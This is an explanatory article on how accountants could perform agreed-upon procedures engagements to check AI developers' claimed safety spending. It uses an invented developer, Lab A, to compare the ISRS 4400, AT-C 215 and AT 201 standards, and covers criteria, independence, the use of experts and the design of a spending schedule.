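# Agreed-upon procedures reports on AI developers' safety spending

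## What these reports are, and why AI safety spending has no accepted measure

In an agreed-upon procedures report, an accountant lists specified checks on a set of figures and states what each one found. The accountant gives no opinion on the figures as a whole. Landlords use such reports to show tenants the basis for a maintenance bill, and companies use them to look into travel expenses or credit card transactions. The client agrees to the checks, and each reader has to judge whether they were the right ones.

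Such checks could apply to some claims by companies that develop advanced AI systems. A developer may say that a certain share of its money or computing power goes to safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing harm, such as research into controlling future models or tests of a current model before its release. An accountant can check whether the people on the developer's list of safety staff appear on its payroll, whether the invoices exist and whether the arithmetic is correct. It is much harder to give an opinion that the share itself is right, because nobody has settled what counts as spending on AI safety.

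As an example, an invented developer, Lab A, spent $4 billion last year, including $2 billion on research and development. It labels $300 million of that $2 billion as safety spending: $180 million for computing, $90 million for staff and $30 million for outside contracts. Its safety share, the amount labelled as safety divided by a stated total, is 15 percent of research and development.

### The parties and the three kinds of engagement

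Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) describes four parties to an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The practitioner is the accountant or firm that performs the checks and signs the report. The engaging party hires the practitioner, the responsible party answers for the figures, and the intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report. In the magazine's example, a landlord hires a practitioner to perform procedures on a schedule of a building's shared maintenance costs, which the landlord will send to the tenants. The landlord is both the engaging party and the responsible party, which is common. Lab A would be the responsible party for its safety share even if someone else, such as an investor, hired the practitioner.

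In the United States the profession's main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), writes the standards for attestation, which is work in which a practitioner reports on a matter for which somebody else is responsible. Attestation comes in three kinds. In an examination the practitioner gathers enough evidence for an opinion on whether the figures meet stated criteria. (The AICPA divides examinations into "assertion-based" and "direct" ones, as the list of standards in O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* shows, but both lead to an opinion.) In a review the practitioner gathers less evidence and gives a more limited conclusion, on whether the figures need any material change. Accountants call what they provide in these two cases assurance. An agreed-upon procedures engagement provides none. Applied to Lab A's figure, the three would produce sentences of quite different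 kinds:

| Engagement | What the practitioner gives | What the practitioner might write |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | An opinion, with reasonable assurance | In our opinion, Lab A's safety share of 15 percent accords with the stated criteria in all material respects. |
| Review | A conclusion, with limited assurance | We are not aware of any material change that Lab A's safety share of 15 percent needs in order to accord with the stated criteria. |
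| Agreed-upon procedures | Findings | We compared the $90 million of safety staff costs in Lab A's schedule with its payroll records and found that the amounts agreed. |

The sentence about payroll is a finding, which is the factual result of one procedure. Another practitioner who repeated the procedure should get the same result. If the payroll records had shown a different amount, the practitioner would have reported an exception, which is an item that does not match what the procedure compared it with. A reader could not learn from either result whether the people on the payroll worked on safety.

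A practitioner who gives an opinion is also responsible for deciding how much evidence is enough to support it. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the engaging party agrees to the procedures and acknowledges that they suit the engagement's purpose. The practitioner could then perform ten checks on Lab A's $30 million of contracts and none on its $180 million of computing, and still produce an accurate report.

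### What suitable criteria are

To give an opinion, a practitioner needs criteria to measure the subject against. For a company's financial statements, the criteria are accounting rules, and an auditor checks whether the company followed them. For other subjects, the practitioner must first establish that suitable criteria exist, meaning benchmarks good enough to measure the subject consistently and without bias.

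The main international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, on the auditor guidance website Ciferi, the standard requires criteria to have five characteristics, and a practitioner cannot accept an engagement if any is missing. Relevant criteria help users make decisions. Complete criteria omit no factor that matters. Reliable criteria allow reasonably consistent evaluation, neutral criteria lead to conclusions free from bias, and understandable criteria lead to conclusions that readers will not interpret in very different ways. The AICPA lists only four characteristics, which are relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Objectivity corresponds to neutrality, and measurability to reliability.

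Practitioners have faced this problem with other new subjects, such as sustainability reporting. *SAAEPS 1* (2018), issued by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, guides practitioners in deciding whether the criteria behind a company's sustainability report are suitable before they agree to give assurance on it. AI safety spending is at an earlier stage and has no established criteria to assess.

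### How AI safety spending measures up

Relevance is the easiest of the five to satisfy. A lawmaker considering a minimum safety share, or an investor comparing two developers, would use the figure. Its relevance is limited because spending is an input. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a developer divides its computing power. It lists the rate at which particular safety work reduces danger as something researchers would have to measure separately. The 15 percent could help a reader judge how much priority Lab A gives to safety, but it would be of little help in judging how safe Lab A's models are.

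Completeness fails in both the numerator and the denominator. The numerator depends on which activities count as safety, and developers draw that boundary in different places for different purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and described it as an addition to the company's existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and users' overreliance on AI. A measure of safety spending might cover only the new team or all of this work. The denominator can vary too. Lab A divides its $300 million by the $2 billion it spends on research and development, which gives 15 percent. Dividing by its total spending would give 7.5 percent.

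Reliability is the most serious failure, because better bookkeeping would not fix it. Much of the work serves two purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI's announcement lists this among current techniques for aligning AI, which means getting a system to do what people intend, but the technique also makes a model more useful to paying customers. Suppose that $100 million of Lab A's safety computing went to such training. Lab A's safety share is 15 percent if a reviewer counts that training as safety, and 10 percent if the reviewer counts it as product development. Measured against Lab A's total spending, the stricter count gives 5 percent. Reviewers could reach all three figures from the same books without making a mistake.

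Gan's model suggests that the distinction between safety and capability work matters for more than accounting. In the model, a regulator commits to a fixed division of computing power before learning how safety research works. In the worst case considered under one set of assumptions, this commitment leaves the probability of catastrophe 5.90 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances AI capabilities eliminates that increase, but knowing whether safety research is weakly productive does not reduce it. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, and the model treats the knowledge as free and perfect.

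The only available rules are the developers' own, so they are not neutral. Lab A would have to write a tagging rule to decide which staff, computing jobs and contracts count as safety, and a high safety share makes Lab A look better. It could count the full cost of every job with some safety benefit. A critic might insist on counting only work with no commercial value, which would bias the figure downward. Ciferi notes that criteria a company develops for itself lack the presumption of suitability that established criteria carry.

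Understandability, at least, can be fixed. A reader told that "fifteen percent goes to safety" has to guess what counts as safety and what total the percentage refers to. A published rule for tagging spending as safety, along with a clear definition of the total, would remove much of the guesswork.

A company's own criteria are not presumed suitable, but a practitioner could still test them and find them good enough. Lab A could write a careful tagging rule and ask for an examination against it. The opinion would state only that Lab A had followed its own rule. A rival with a looser rule could get an equally favourable opinion on a higher share, and readers would very likely compare the two percentages.

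Agreed-upon procedures avoid much of the difficulty because the consistency requirement applies to each check. According to Journal of Accountancy, the procedures should lead to reasonably consistent findings. Two practitioners who disagree about whether human-feedback training is safety work can still compare the same computing log with the same line of Lab A's schedule and find the same difference.

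### What public figures show

Published accounts don't show the safety share of a developer's spending because they sort costs in other ways. In February 2026 Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, broke down the spending of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Their categories were computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. For Z.ai in the first half of 2025 they counted expenses of $312 million: $183 million for research computing, $9 million for computing to run models for users, $72 million for staff and $48 million for other items. Those amounts include whatever Z.ai spent on safety, but the breakdown doesn't list it separately.

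Epoch AI had to rely on press reports for Anthropic's 2025 expenses, which it put at $9.7 billion. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing has since given a more accurate figure of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The three main costs in the public filing are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus. The company has, however, separately estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one sample week of July 2026.

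Secrecy may explain part of this gap, but the records are also thin. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that it plans and assesses its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that manages its computers as one pool has no ready-made record of safety jobs to give an accountant. Gan concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts that an audit of safety computing would need.

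Another approach is to count what the companies publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

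Finke acknowledged that the method gives a short blog post the same weight as a major research paper, and that the three companies differ in what they publish. The fall at Anthropic might mean only that its product teams had begun to post more. When Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum, readers pointed out more weaknesses, including that the count had missed a separate website where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear exclusively.

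The most serious objection is that developers publish little of their work on making their best models more capable. Finke replied that successful results would surely appear after about six months, and the commenter answered that they rarely do. If the commenter is right, the count omits a large part of the companies' research, and safety's share of publications will tend to overstate its share of effort. The missing Anthropic posts bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The sizes of both errors are unknown, so the estimate is some evidence of what the companies choose to show the public but very weak evidence of their budgets.

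### Why people want the number

Several proposals, some of which Gan surveys, would turn the safety share into a commitment or a legal minimum. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, proposed in August 2026 that regulators set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. A developer could meet one proposal's safety minimum and miss the other's, because the first is a share of the budget that includes ethical use and the second is a share of computing power that covers only transparent research.

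Gan's model also shows why the share of computing power given to safety research can matter in policy arguments. The model starts with a developer that gives 5 percent to safety, in a scenario with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Raising the share to about 15 percent, by taking computing power from customers, lowers that probability to about 58 percent. Gan takes the starting risk from the AI Futures Project's scenario and does not present it as an estimate. Anyone who finds such reasoning persuasive will want to know whether a developer that reports giving 15 percent to safety actually gives that much or only 5 percent.

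Existing commitments do not provide the figure. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which independent auditors are to assess the companies' internal controls over their models. Gan points out that the accord does not specify an amount of computing for safety research.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power) to controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team it had set up for this work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reports that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.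 The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The accounts agree well enough that the shortage was probably real. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because of how the company worded it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first with most of the computing power in the fourth year. Under the last reading, a small allocation in the first year would have been on schedule. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so the computing power given to one team need not have been the whole amount. To check the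 pledge, an accountant would have needed OpenAI to provide the quantity of computing power it had secured by July 2023, the amount due in each year, and a rule for deciding which teams' use counted.

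## Choosing the standard and deciding whether to accept the work

Before a practitioner checks any of Lab A's figures, the parties must choose which professional standard governs the work, and the practitioner must decide whether to accept the engagement. Three standards could apply, and they differ on whether the practitioner needs criteria, who must agree to the procedures, and whether the practitioner must be independent of the developer.

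Outside the United States, the usual choice is the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400. It covers financial and non-financial subjects and applies to engagements whose terms were agreed on or after 1 January 2022. The IAASB's examples include passenger numbers, greenhouse gas emissions and the eligibility of expenses claimed from a funding programme. The last is the closest to safety spending, although a funding programme normally has written rules on which expenses it covers.

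In the United States, a practitioner would normally use AT-C 215, the section of the AICPA's attestation standards on agreed-upon procedures. The AICPA rewrote it in December 2019 through Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 19 (SSAE 19), and the new version applies to reports dated on or after 15 July 2021. Government auditors follow the same rules because the US government's auditing standards incorporate them, as the agency that audits defence contractors notes in its work programme (DCAA, 2025).

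The third standard is *AT Section 201 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The text dates from 2001, when it was an AICPA standard, and is part of the PCAOB's rules for work connected with audits of listed companies. Even if Lab A were listed on a stock market, AT 201 would therefore probably not apply to a voluntary report on its safety share, though a regulator or a contract could require its use.

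When a company offers shares to the public, the underwriting banks often want an accountant to check figures in the prospectus and report the results in a comfort letter. AT 201 excludes comfort letters, and so does the AICPA's standard, according to the summary in *AT-C 215 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*. An underwriter of an AI developer's shares who wanted a safety figure checked would need an engagement under different rules.

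| | ISRS 4400 (Revised) | AICPA AT-C 215 since SSAE 19 | PCAOB AT 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No requirement for suitable criteria | No requirement for suitable criteria | The parties agree criteria for the findings, and these must also meet the general conditions for attestation work |
| Written assertion by the responsible party | Not required | Optional | Generally not required |
| Who agrees the procedures | The practitioner and the engaging party; other users may join them | The engaging party, which acknowledges in writing that the procedures suit the purpose | The practitioner and every specified party, meaning each user the report names |
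| Independence | Not required, unless national rules or a contract add it | Required from the responsible party, with an exception where law compels the work | Required |

### How the AICPA dropped its criteria requirement

Under the older AICPA rules, Lab A would have struggled to get a report. EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) compares the old requirements with the new ones. Under the old ones, the responsible party had to prepare the subject matter in accordance with suitable criteria. The practitioner had to request an assertion from that party that it had done so, and disclose in the report if none was provided. Each specified party had to accept responsibility for the procedures and their sufficiency, and the practitioner had to restrict the report's use to those parties.

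Lab A would have had to persuade the practitioner that its own tagging rule was suitable, even though every current definition of safety spending has problems. According to EY, companies that could not meet the old conditions sometimes went without an accountant. Others paid for a consulting report that only they could use, or for a more extensive and costlier examination.

SSAE 19 removed the criteria requirement, the duty to request an assertion and the need for users' agreement. The AICPA's standard-setting board made these changes partly because companies wanted accountants' help in communicating with a wider audience, and partly to stay close to the revision of ISRS 4400 that the IAASB was then preparing. Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Issues Standards for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* quoted Bob Dohrer, the AICPA's chief auditor, on the need for auditors' expertise in "rapidly evolving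 subject matters". Safety spending fits that description, though he was not talking about AI.

One of EY's examples of a newly possible engagement resembles Lab A's case. A large company wants to show all its employees its progress towards its own diversity hiring goals. It cannot practically ask every employee to approve the procedures, so under the old rules it could not have given them such a report. Lab A has the same difficulty with a figure it wants to show to investors, lawmakers and the public.

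Without the assertion, Lab A can hand over its schedule and never declare that the schedule is right by any recognised standard. The practitioner must still ask the engaging party for representations, which are written statements made for the purposes of the engagement. One of the PCAOB's examples is a statement that all relevant records were available. Lab A could truthfully sign that statement about its computing logs while taking no position on whether 15 percent is the correct share.

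A larger drawback is that users no longer have to agree to the procedures. When they did, an investor could object before the work began that the procedures did not cover computing. Now Lab A can settle the procedures with the practitioner, and the investor first sees them in the finished report. Some practitioners may prefer to keep the old step. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms against liability, offers its members an engagement letter for SSAE 19 work that both the engaging party and the intended users sign. By signing, they acknowledge that the procedures are sufficient as well as appropriate. CAMICO has a commercial interest in avoiding claims, but asking users to sign also gives them a chance to request better procedures.

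### AT 201 still requires agreed criteria

Under AT 201, the practitioner and the specified parties must agree on the criteria for determining findings, and the specific subject matter must allow "reasonably consistent measurement". The subject matter and the criteria must also meet conditions in the PCAOB's *AT Section 101 Attest Engagements*, the general standard for examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures.

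How much this matters for Lab A depends on how the practitioner defines the subject matter. If it is the share of spending that goes to safety, the engagement fails because there is no consistent way to measure it. If it is the cost of computing jobs tagged as safety in Lab A's log, two people who add up the same column will get the same total. The PCAOB also allows the procedures to include the criteria, so a criterion can be as simple as whether two amounts agree. A practitioner could probably accept this narrower engagement, as long as the report described its subject as tagged costs and made no claim about safety spending in general.

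The rule on users is the bigger obstacle to a public report. Each specified party must agree to the procedures and take responsibility for their sufficiency, ordinarily in direct contact with the practitioner, and nobody else may use the report. Lab A could arrange this with its board and two investors, but not with everyone who might read a press release.

### What ISRS 4400 requires in place of criteria

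Under paragraph 21 of ISRS 4400, the IAASB's standard for agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner must understand the purpose of the engagement and must refuse it if aware of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for that purpose. Paragraph 22 also requires the practitioner to be able to describe the procedures and findings objectively, in terms that are "not subject to varying interpretations". Under paragraph A12, another practitioner should be able to reproduce the findings. The standard's rules on accepting an engagement do not require the practitioner to assess whether the criteria are suitable.

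The lack of an agreed definition of safety could still be a problem under these rules. If people disagree about what safety spending is, any procedure that relies on the word "safety" will be open to varying interpretations. In an example in ISRS 4400, the IAASB considers that a procedure to "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" would probably not qualify, partly because people differ on what is reasonable. A procedure to determine whether human-feedback training was safety work would fail for the same reason.

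But a practitioner can avoid the question by comparing records, such as the tags in Lab A's computing log and those in its schedule. Lab A can also stipulate a definition. When the law requires a practitioner to use an unclear term, the IAASB suggests defining it in the report, and this would also work for a term in Lab A's tagging rule. The definition has to be clear enough for two practitioners to apply it the same way, but nobody outside Lab A has to accept it as a good account of safety.

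The requirement on wording is therefore much weaker than the requirement for suitable criteria. Of the five characteristics that the IAASB requires of criteria for assurance, ISRS 4400 keeps reliability and understandability, but only for each procedure taken by itself. Relevance is covered by the engaging party's acknowledgement that the procedures suit the purpose. Neutrality is protected mainly when the practitioner notices that somebody has chosen the procedures to mislead. The acceptance conditions do not require completeness, so every procedure could meet the standard even if Lab A's schedule left out work that a critic would call safety, or included work that a critic would call product development.

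The need for reproducible findings can make a definition a poorer measure of safety work. Suppose Lab A's tagging rule counts "jobs whose main purpose is safety". Practitioners would disagree about main purposes, so Lab A changes the rule to count jobs that members of its safety teams started. Anyone with a staff list can apply the new rule, but it would count a job that a safety team runs to improve a product and miss a safety test that an engineer on a product team runs.

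### Independence

A practitioner is independent if they have no financial interest in the client, or relationship with it, that could sway the work or appear to. AT 201 and the AICPA both require independence, though the AICPA makes an exception when a law or regulation obliges the practitioner to accept the engagement. Journal of Accountancy explains that an interpretation in the AICPA's code of conduct requires independence only from the responsible party. If an investor hired the practitioner to check Lab A's figures, the practitioner would need to be independent of Lab A but not of the investor.

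ISRS 4400 does not require the practitioner to be independent. The ethics code it relies on, from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), has no independence requirements for agreed-upon procedures, though national rules or a contract may add them. The code does require objectivity, which means practitioners must not let bias, conflicts of interest or other people's influence compromise their judgment. A firm that earned large consulting fees from Lab A could therefore sign a report under ISRS 4400 if it could remain objective and no other rule prevented it.

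There is a reasonable case for this. The IAASB points out that the practitioner needs only limited professional judgment while performing the procedures, because the parties have already agreed on them and another practitioner should get equivalent results. A biased accountant therefore has little room to influence a finding such as whether an invoice matches a ledger.

The case is weaker for a public claim about AI safety. The practitioner still uses judgment in discussing which procedures to perform, deciding whether the engagement meets the acceptance conditions and describing exceptions. A firm that depends on Lab A's fees has a reason to accommodate the lab in each of these judgments. Another practitioner could in principle repeat the checks, but Lab A is unlikely to open its payroll and computing logs to its critics, so in practice readers have to trust the first practitioner.

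A practitioner working under ISRS 4400 can voluntarily agree to meet independence requirements, and this seems worth insisting on for a report that Lab A plans to publish. The IAASB raises this possibility for a practitioner who also audits the client's financial statements, because users may assume that the auditor is independent for the other work too. Lab A's auditor would be a natural candidate for the engagement because it has already worked with the lab's ledger and payroll.

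SSAE 19 allows practitioners to help design the procedures, which raised a further concern about independence. According to Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's ethics division saw no actual threat, because the engaging party must still agree to the procedures and acknowledge that they suit the purpose. That reasoning is persuasive for the procedures, but it would be much less persuasive if the practitioner also wrote Lab A's tagging rule or prepared its schedule, because the practitioner would then be checking figures it had helped produce.

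### Signs that the work is unsuitable

Under ISRS 4400, a practitioner may accept the work only if the engaging party acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate for the engagement's purpose and the practitioner knows of no facts suggesting otherwise. Paragraph A28 gives three examples of such facts: the procedures were selected to bias users' decisions, the subject matter is unreliable, and an assurance engagement or advisory service may serve users better.

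All of these depend on the purpose. Comparing Lab A's $90 million of safety staff costs with its payroll is a sensible way to help readers see whether the schedule agrees with the company's records, but a poor way to help them decide whether Lab A devotes enough effort to safety. If a practitioner lets Lab A describe the purpose vaguely, for example as "supporting confidence in our safety commitments", the practitioner has no basis for judging whether any procedure is appropriate.

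A selection of checks can be biased even when every check is accurate, for example if a report has ten checks on Lab A's contracts and none on its computing. Whether a practitioner may accept that engagement under ISRS 4400 depends on its purpose and on why the computing checks are missing. If Lab A's board has asked only about contracts, the selection is reasonable. If Lab A plans to publicise its 15 percent figure and dropped the computing checks because a trial run found jobs without tags, the practitioner has good evidence that Lab A intends to mislead.

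Both ISRS 4400 and SSAE 19 let the parties develop or modify procedures during the engagement, which helps when nobody knows at the start what a developer's logs contain. It also lets a developer remove a procedure once the result looks bad. Under ISRS 4400, the acceptance conditions apply again to any procedure the parties add or modify, and the practitioner must record the engaging party's agreement to the change. If a developer drops computing checks after the first exceptions, the practitioner has to reconsider whether to continue.

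Unreliable subject matter is a separate problem from a disputed definition. Lab A could keep excellent records under a debatable tagging rule, with each job's tag fixed when the job began, or poor records under a sensible rule. If Lab A manages its computers as one pool, as Anthropic has described doing, staff may have to rebuild the safety figure from memory after the year ends. A practitioner could still compare the rebuilt schedule with the rebuilt log and find that they agree perfectly, because the same people made both at the same time. That finding would be true but nearly useless to somebody who wanted to know how Lab A had used its computers.

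A practitioner can sometimes accept an engagement even when the records are poor. For example, a regulator might hire a practitioner to count how many of Lab A's computing jobs have no tag or have a tag added later. The procedures would suit the engagement's purpose because the regulator would want to learn how unreliable the data is. ISRS 4400 would still require the practitioner to expect to obtain the information the procedures need, which here includes the logs and the record of changes.

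Whether assurance would serve users better is the hardest of these judgments for AI safety spending. Many readers want to know whether Lab A really spends 15 percent on safety, and answering that requires an opinion. Normally the practitioner could suggest an examination instead, but the lack of accepted criteria makes that difficult here, and an examination against Lab A's own tagging rule would not settle the question. An advisory engagement to help Lab A set up proper records might do more good in the first year, though a practitioner who helped would need to consider independence before checking the results.

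A practitioner who cannot give an opinion should not assume that agreed-upon procedures are an acceptable substitute. If users need an answer that findings cannot give, the procedures are unsuitable even when nothing better is available. Findings can still help users with a narrower question, such as whether the spending schedule matches the payroll.

### The developer, an investor and a regulator

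If Lab A hires the practitioner, it is both the engaging party and the responsible party. The risk of a biased selection is highest in this case, because Lab A chooses the procedures, answers for the figures and benefits from a good result. The IAASB suggests ways for a practitioner to get more comfort about the procedures, such as asking the engaging party to send them to intended users, to discuss them with the users' representatives or to obtain the users' acknowledgement. Lab A can't consult the whole public, but it could consult its main investors, a few outside safety researchers and the staff of lawmakers who have asked about the figure. If Lab A refused to show the procedures to any of them before the work began, the practitioner would have reason to ask why.

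The practitioner could reasonably accept Lab A's engagement if the purpose were to help readers see whether the schedule agrees with the company's records, and if the procedures covered computing, staff and contracts. Computing matters most because it makes up 60 percent of the claimed safety spending. The practitioner should decline if Lab A insists that the stated purpose be to confirm that 15 percent of its research and development spending goes to safety, because payroll, invoices and logs with Lab A's own tags can't confirm that.

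Suppose an investor's contract with Lab A requires at least 12 percent of the lab's research and development spending to go to safety. The investor chooses the procedures to inform its own decision, so it has little reason to mislead itself, and the practitioner can compare the procedures with the contract, as the IAASB suggests. But if the contract doesn't define "safety", Lab A's compliance may depend on whether human-feedback training counts, because its safety share is 15 percent with that training and 10 percent without it. The practitioner can't settle this by applying procedures to the records, and should ask the investor and Lab A to agree on a definition or limit the engagement's purpose to reporting both totals.

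The investor also depends on Lab A for access. If the contract gives no right to inspect computing logs and Lab A will supply only a summary, the practitioner may have no reason to expect to get the information the procedures require. The investor could also bias the procedures for its own reasons. For example, a fund that wants to leave the deal could ask for procedures only on the items most likely to produce exceptions, and show the report to other investors. The warning about biased procedures applies to that selection as much as to one that favors Lab A.

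A regulator would usually be the client that raises the fewest concerns about bias, and in one of the IAASB's illustrative reports a regulator hires the practitioner to check the records of a company it oversees. The wording of the procedures may cause more trouble, because a law could direct the practitioner to "verify that safety expenditure is genuine", which is open to several readings and sounds like assurance. Under ISRS 4400, the practitioner can ask the regulator to change the procedure or, if the law prevents a change, to define the term in the report. If the regulator did neither, the procedure would fail the condition on wording.

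Unlike Lab A or the investor, the regulator can write one definition of safety spending for every developer. That would make the procedures much more useful, but it could also make them the wrong choice, because a detailed public definition might qualify as suitable criteria, and a regulator that enforced a minimum share would probably want an opinion on whether each developer had met it. Agreed-upon procedures would then make most sense as a first step, while the regulator learned what developers' records could support.

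### When to decline

A practitioner asked to report on Lab A's safety share should decline if the engaging party won't acknowledge that the procedures suit the engagement's purpose, if the practitioner knows that they don't, or if only an opinion could meet that purpose. The practitioner also has reason to decline if Lab A rebuilt records after the event and the report's users will take them for a history of what happened, or if Lab A won't open computing logs that a procedure depends on. If the practitioner can't word a procedure so that a second practitioner would get an equivalent result, they should at least leave it out, and should decline the whole engagement if the remaining procedures no longer suit its purpose.

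The IAASB notes that accepting the work may also be wrong if the practitioner doubts management's integrity enough that the engagement is likely to be affected. It would be relevant if the developer's publicity last year inflated the share of spending that went to safety, although one disputed classification would not prove dishonesty. If information emerges after the work has begun that would have led the firm to refuse it, the partner in charge must tell the firm promptly so that it can act.

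If a practitioner declines the engagement, Lab A may find a less careful one, and the public may end up with a worse report. But neither ISRS 4400 nor SSAE 19 lets a practitioner accept unsuitable procedures just because a competitor would. A practitioner who declines can explain what would have to change, such as adding the computing checks or narrowing the purpose, so that Lab A can return with an acceptable engagement.

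### Using an AI researcher as the practitioner's expert

Accountants can trace invoices and payroll entries, but few could read the configuration file of a training job. ISRS 4400 lets the practitioner use an expert from another field to help discuss the procedures or perform some of them. The IAASB's examples are a lawyer who advises on the legal side of a procedure and a chemist who measures the toxins in a sample of grain. AT 201 has similar rules and requires the specified parties to agree explicitly to a specialist's involvement.

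An AI researcher could help with Lab A's computing log much as the chemist helps with the grain. The researcher could report whether the file for a selected job names a dataset of human ratings, and another researcher who opened the file should report the same. But even a qualified researcher's opinion on whether the job was really safety work would be a judgment rather than a finding, because AI researchers disagree about whether human-feedback training counts as safety. Chemists, by contrast, have shared methods for measuring a toxin. Researchers may be more useful earlier, in helping the parties replace vague terms with facts that appear in the records.

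The practitioner keeps sole responsibility for the findings. Before the work starts, the partner in charge must be satisfied that the practitioner can be involved closely enough in the expert's work to take that responsibility. If the computing procedures are too technical for this, the practitioner may leave them out, and Lab A or the investor can hire the expert separately. Readers would then get two documents, and the practitioner's report would cover only the remaining procedures. That report would omit most of Lab A's claimed safety spending, so the practitioner would have to reconsider whether those procedures suited the purpose.

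ISRS 4400 already requires the practitioner to evaluate an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. In January 2026 the IAASB published amendments that add paragraph 29A, under which the practitioner must not use an expert who lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or whose objectivity is under threats that the practitioner cannot remove or reduce to an acceptable level (IAASB, 2026). For agreed-upon procedures, the amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so an engagement on Lab A's safety share that begins in October 2026 falls under the existing text.

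The ban is a smaller change than it looks. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), in which the board's staff explain the amendments, the parallel standard for auditors had already implied the ban. The board first proposed to leave it in the explanatory guidance. Several commenters wanted an explicit requirement, partly to make practice consistent in countries that have not adopted the IESBA's ethics code, and the board agreed.

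Objectivity will probably be harder to establish than competence. People who understand a frontier developer's training jobs are likely to have worked for a developer, own shares in one or want a job at one. Some commenters on the amendments raised a similar concern about places where experts are scarce, and asked the IAASB to make clear that safeguards can make an expert acceptable. The wording of the ban allows for such safeguards. A former employee of a rival who holds no shares in any developer might be acceptable, especially if a second researcher repeats a sample of the checks.

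A researcher who helped write Lab A's tagging rule is a much worse choice. In its guidance for assurance engagements, the IAASB says there may be no adequate safeguard when a proposed expert played a significant role in preparing the information. That guidance does not formally apply to agreed-upon procedures, but the conflict is the same, because the researcher would be applying a rule they helped write to figures Lab A had produced with it.

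## Turning a claimed safety share into a schedule that can be checked

To check a claim that 15 percent of research spending goes to safety, a practitioner needs a schedule, which is the developer's table of the figures to which the procedures apply. Before Lab A can draw one up, it has to choose a unit, a period and a total, decide whether to count planned or actual spending, and write a rule for what counts as safety. Each choice can change the percentage and depends on different records.

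Lab A's schedule covers the year after the one described so far. Its research and development spending has doubled to $4,000 million and its safety spending has doubled to $600 million, so the safety share is still 15 percent. The $600 million consists of $400 million for computing, $150 million for staff and $50 million for outside contracts.

Anthropic has published a real figure of this kind. Its post of 17 September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

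### Dollars, computing hours or headcount

Money is the only one of these units that lets Lab A add staff, computing and contracts together. The general ledger, where the company records its costs, supports the total, while payroll records and invoices support parts of it. The price of computing is the weak point because Lab A manages its chips as one pool, so no supplier invoices each job and the finance team has to set an internal price. At $2 per chip-hour, safety jobs that used 200 million chip-hours cost $400 million. If the finance team cut the price to $1.60 after renting cheaper capacity, safety spending would fall by $80 million without any change in the research.

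Computing hours avoid that problem, and the software that runs the jobs records them automatically. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But new chips do more computing per hour than old ones. Suppose safety teams use 200 hours on old chips while other researchers use 800 hours on chips that are two and a half times as fast. The safety teams then use 20 percent of the hours but only about 9 percent of the computing.

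Computing hours also leave out the work people do. Anthropic acknowledged that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A team that spent three months reading a model's answers for signs of deception would hardly show up in a computing figure.

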